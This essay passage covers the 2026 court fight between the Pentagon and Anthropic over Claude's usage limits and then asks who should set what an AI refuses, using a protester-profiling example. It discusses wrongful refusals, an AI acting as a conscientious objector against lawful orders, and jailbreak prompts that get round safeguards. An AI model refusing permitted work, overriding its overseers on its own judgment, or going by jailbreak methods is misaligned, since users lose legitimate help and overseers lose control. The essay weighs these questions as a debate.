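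China came closest to this with its pandemic codes, which affected where people could go each day. But the codes enforced a few simple rules, with local staff to back them up. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026), also by Chen and Zhan, argues that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, because they watch themselves and one another. The effect fades, it argues, as people get used to the cameras and learn what they can get away with. For example, a driver may slow down for every camera in the first month, but by the sixth month slow down only for the ones that have led to a fine.

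A government could sustain the effect by punishing people more often and more visibly, but that would remind them that it is watching. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines a survey experiment with 50 interviews in China, found that learning about digital surveillance and censorship slightly increased people's negative emotions and greatly reduced their positive ones. Xu similarly thinks that dictators do best to publicise a few arrests as a deterrent and hide the rest. This approach suits a government that wants to prevent protests, since most citizens never encounter the system, but it is much less suited to managing everyone's daily behaviour, because people can't adjust to rules and penalties they don't know about.

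A state could use rewards and suggestions instead, as Mara's insurer does, and people might resent those less. None of these studies shows a state succeeding at this across a whole population, and none covers the searchable cameras that Chinese cities began installing in 2026. Software that can describe what people are doing makes detailed rules about daily life easier to enforce. The state would still have to decide what it wanted from each person, attach consequences that people cared about, and obtain AI models that had not been trained to refuse the work.

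## Who decides what an AI will refuse to do

An AI model refuses a job because somebody decided that it should. Every plan for AI leaves somebody with that decision, and in 2026 the US Department of War went to court with Anthropic over who it should be. (The department is the former Department of Defense, and most people still call it the Pentagon.)

### Two prohibitions and a label

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks. Anthropic relaxed its terms for this work. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the company let the military use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare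 and mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

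The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, the judges noted in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Hegseth had also issued a broader directive against military contractors doing business with Anthropic, but a judge in California blocked it in March (Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* describes both measures).

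Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts, and it won in only one. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under a law about sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she also found the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

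On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but he counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" must mean something underhand because it appears in a list that includes sabotage, and so can't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions.

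On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon's label remains in effect while the request is pending.

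Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying the company forbids using its software to develop weapons. That conflicts with RedState's account, in which Anthropic allowed weapons development and objected only to lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

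### Software that an army can rely on

The government's best argument is that an army can't plan operations around equipment if the supplier may decide halfway through that the operation breaks the terms of use. This applies even if Anthropic isn't hostile. Dwarkesh Patel, who supports Anthropic's refusal, makes the same case. He imagines Elon Musk selling the military access to his Starlink satellites but reserving the right to cancel if he decides that Congress hasn't authorised the war. Patel thinks no military could give a company that power over technology its operations rely on, even though the condition sounds reasonable. In the government's place, he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms.

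The Pentagon had some evidence for its fear. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, but Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had also refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, though Anthropic later resolved the problem.

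Hegseth first claimed that Anthropic had an "operational veto" over models already running on classified systems. Anthropic called this false, and the government dropped the claim. In the appeal, Anthropic's lawyers complained that he had switched to a new fear, that the company would secretly build limits into a future model and the Pentagon's tests would miss them (Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains each new version, since the Pentagon can't keep using an old one for ever.

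Even rare refusals could cause trouble. If a headquarters sends a model 50,000 requests a day and the model wrongly refuses one in 10,000, staff will get five wrongful refusals a day without knowing when to expect them. But every supplier's model can fail like this. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is a reason to test all models thoroughly, including those from a rival that accepts the Pentagon's terms.

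Anthropic's supporters can accept nearly all of this and still say that the Pentagon should have bought from someone else. The Pentagon's need for reliable software doesn't explain why it had to treat a company that openly refused a contract term as a security threat. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes seventeen former national security officials warning that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could get it blacklisted.

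The government can answer that removing Claude from its own systems would achieve little if contractors kept using it to build those systems. This is a fair reason to restrict contractors on Pentagon work. The majority allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude, so it is unclear whether a narrower restriction would have been enough. The restriction may also spread beyond Pentagon work. Patel points out that if Claude writes the code for a cloud service the Pentagon rents, it will be hard to separate Pentagon work from other work.

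The two sides also disagree about what the Pentagon was buying. Few people think a rifle maker should choose the targets, but Claude can do the work of an analyst, and an analyst can refuse. Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in the army, the government and private companies within twenty years. If those systems obey every lawful order, the state will have few staff left who might refuse. The Pentagon's promise to stay within the law doesn't replace that check, because the data broker loophole keeps a lot of surveillance lawful.

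### A censor's toolkit

A developer that can train a model to refuse to spy on people can also train it to refuse to discuss a massacre. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann (2026), argues that the methods for making models safe are "purpose-agnostic". Whoever controls a model can use them to withhold or slant information, and every improvement in them helps censors too. Ball and Hackemann, like Katsas, look at what a developer does to a model, but they think the developer's purpose matters a great deal.

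*Could AI be used to manage human behaviour?* describes three stages at which someone can intervene. Before training, developers filter the text that the model will learn from. Software that removes pornographic websites by counting obscene words can also remove pages that mention a particular protest. Filtering at this stage is expensive because the developer has to train the model from scratch. But it has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat what it has never read unless someone supplies it later.

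After this first training, the developer teaches the model how to answer. The developer may ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer, or may write down principles and train the model to follow them. Anyone who chooses the people or writes the principles can favour one political view. Changing the model at this stage costs less than repeating the first training, though users can sometimes get round the changes with carefully worded prompts.

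The easiest controls to apply work while the model is running. The company puts a system prompt, a set of instructions usually hidden from users, before each conversation, and can rewrite it in minutes. It can also run a separate filter that blocks an answer before or after the model writes it.

China uses all three. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require output to fit "socialist core values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Companies filter their training data for forbidden keywords, and the Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models on approved material. The internet regulator reportedly makes companies test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. Financial Times journalists watched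 the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping, then replace it with a refusal.

Chinese censorship also affects models that nobody meant to censor. Ball and Hackemann cite research showing that Western models omit information when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text they were trained on had already been censored.

Their example of a private owner is Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the model Grok. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and gender, and Grok's answers soon changed. In 2025 Grok also promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann treat this as deliberate, but xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and the episode doesn't prove that Musk ordered it. Either way, the episode shows that somebody could change what Grok told its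 users by editing a few lines. But the method was crude, and after an update told Grok to be more "politically incorrect", it praised Hitler.

The American government has also begun to set conditions. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers must not build in. The order is far milder than the Chinese rules, since it covers only what the government buys and a company can partly meet it by disclosing its system prompt or its written rules for the model. But officials judge what counts as neutral, and a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions may change its model for everyone. Ball and Hackemann fear that any large market with strict rules could have this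 effect.

*Could AI be used to manage human behaviour?* supports continued work on alignment, because models without safeguards would help criminals and could harm vulnerable users. It proposes that developers show independent auditors how they trained a model, and that researchers build standard tests for censorship that work without a developer's cooperation. For example, a tester could ask a model to criticise each of fifty heads of government and see whether it refuses for only one. The paper also proposes preserving competition between models, teaching the public to look out for manipulation, and getting researchers to take the misuse of their own work more seriously.

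These remedies depend on people being free to act on what the tests find. A test might show that a Chinese model conceals the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but a user in Beijing can't lawfully switch to an American one. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably stop the government from dictating a private model's opinions, but it may also protect an owner who dictates them. Competition and outside tests would do more good there, because users can switch models. Ball and Hackemann also discuss a libertarian view that people should welcome "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, as protection against censorship. But the prompts that get a model to discuss banned history may also get it to help with a weapon.

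### Five candidates for the final say

The Pentagon wanted the law to set Claude's limits and the executive to decide which lawful tasks to give it. Anthropic wanted to set two of the limits itself. The user or the AI could also set limits.

| Who has the final say | Abuse it makes harder | Abuse it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Censorship and meddling by companies or officials | Anything the user wants to do to other people |
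| The developer | Misuse by customers, including governments | An owner imposing his views or interests on millions of users |
| The elected government | Rule by companies that nobody elected | Leaders using AI against opponents and minorities |
| The law | Crimes ordered by a user, an employer or an official | Oppression that the law allows |
| The AI's own ethical judgement | Cruel orders, even lawful ones | Harm from mistaken values that nobody can overrule |

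This example compares how each would handle an order to profile protesters. Thousands of people have demonstrated three times against a new detention centre. An analyst at a federal agency asks an AI model to combine phone locations, which the agency bought from a data broker, with public social media posts. She wants a list of everyone who attended all three demonstrations, with a guess at who organised them and who will come to the next. The agency's lawyers say this is legal.

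If the user decides what the model refuses, the model makes the list, because the analyst is the user. The protesters aren't using the model, so this rule gives them no protection. Their own assistants could advise them to leave their phones at home next time, but the agency already has the records. This is why the liberal rules for AI put other people's rights above the user's wishes.

Whether the AI agrees to the analyst's request now depends on what its developer has written. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions and not to influence them by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It also asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have always needed, and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic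 asks Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold those involved to account, and whether they are acting openly.

OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. Within those limits, users have wide freedom to discuss any viewpoint. The 2025 version prohibits using the models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance, undermine people's autonomy through manipulation, or erode participation in civic life.

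A model that followed either text would have good reason to refuse the analyst, especially if the agency kept the list secret. But she could say that she was looking for three people who threw petrol bombs, and a few hundred names may not count as "mass" surveillance. Patel thinks the Pentagon has good reason to distrust such vague terms. Anthropic says that its constitution covers only its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the protesters can't tell from the published text what a model built for the agency would do. A developer whose rules protect them now can also change those rules later or get a new owner.

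If the elected government decides, the model carries out the request because the government made it. Voters could object at the next election, but only if they found out, and the people on the list may be organising the opposition's campaign. A republican would want a different branch of government to decide. If Congress banned the profiling of peaceful protesters, the ban would bind every supplier and agency, and the Pentagon could no longer complain that a private company was making the rules. Voters could also help write a model's limits, as supporters of democratic alignment propose, though a majority that disliked the protesters might allow the list.

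**The law.** In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for order them to break it. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would commit crimes human staff might refuse to commit. Punishing the person who gave the order may not be enough, particularly in government, where officials often have immunity and a president can pardon them. So they want the agent itself to refuse, above all when it exercises the government's power.

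A law-following agent wouldn't simply accept the lawyers' word. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement, so the agent would ask which investigation the list was for. If the analyst named a real one, it might compile a list of suspects in the petrol bombings and leave out the other marchers. If she couldn't name one, it would refuse. This result is attractive because the agent enforces a rule made by Congress rather than the developer's own morality.

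But someone must still decide what the law means when it is unclear, and the agent may have to act long before a court rules. Developers could tell it to ask an independent lawyer in doubtful cases, which would be slow, or to follow the executive's interpretation, which would return the final say to the government. The proposal also wouldn't prevent profiling that is lawful, and a dictator can make profiling lawful by decree. O'Keefe's agent would stop some of what the Pentagon might do with Claude, but not the lawful surveillance that Anthropic refused to allow.

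An AI could refuse a request based on its own judgement. It might decline to help with a police list of marchers, even if every court had approved the list, because it thought people should be able to march without ending up in a police file. Anthropic gives Claude some of this freedom. Claude may decline as a conscientious objector, but Anthropic asks it not to deceive the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or resist being corrected or shut down. Anthropic also says Claude's support for checks on power needn't depend on the law requiring them.

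Anthropic limits this freedom because nobody can yet verify that training has given a model good values. A model with bad values might help persecute the protesters because it believed they were dangerous, or refuse to help with a legitimate search for a bomber. If it could resist correction, nobody could fix either mistake.

If an agency asks a thousand clerks to compile such lists, some will refuse, some will warn a journalist, and most will probably comply. A thousand copies of one model will nearly all give the same answer. If they refuse, the agency gets no list from any of them, which is more protection than clerks ever gave, but if they comply, no one in the office will object. Because the developer trained the values that all the copies share, trusting the AI's own judgement still means trusting the developer.
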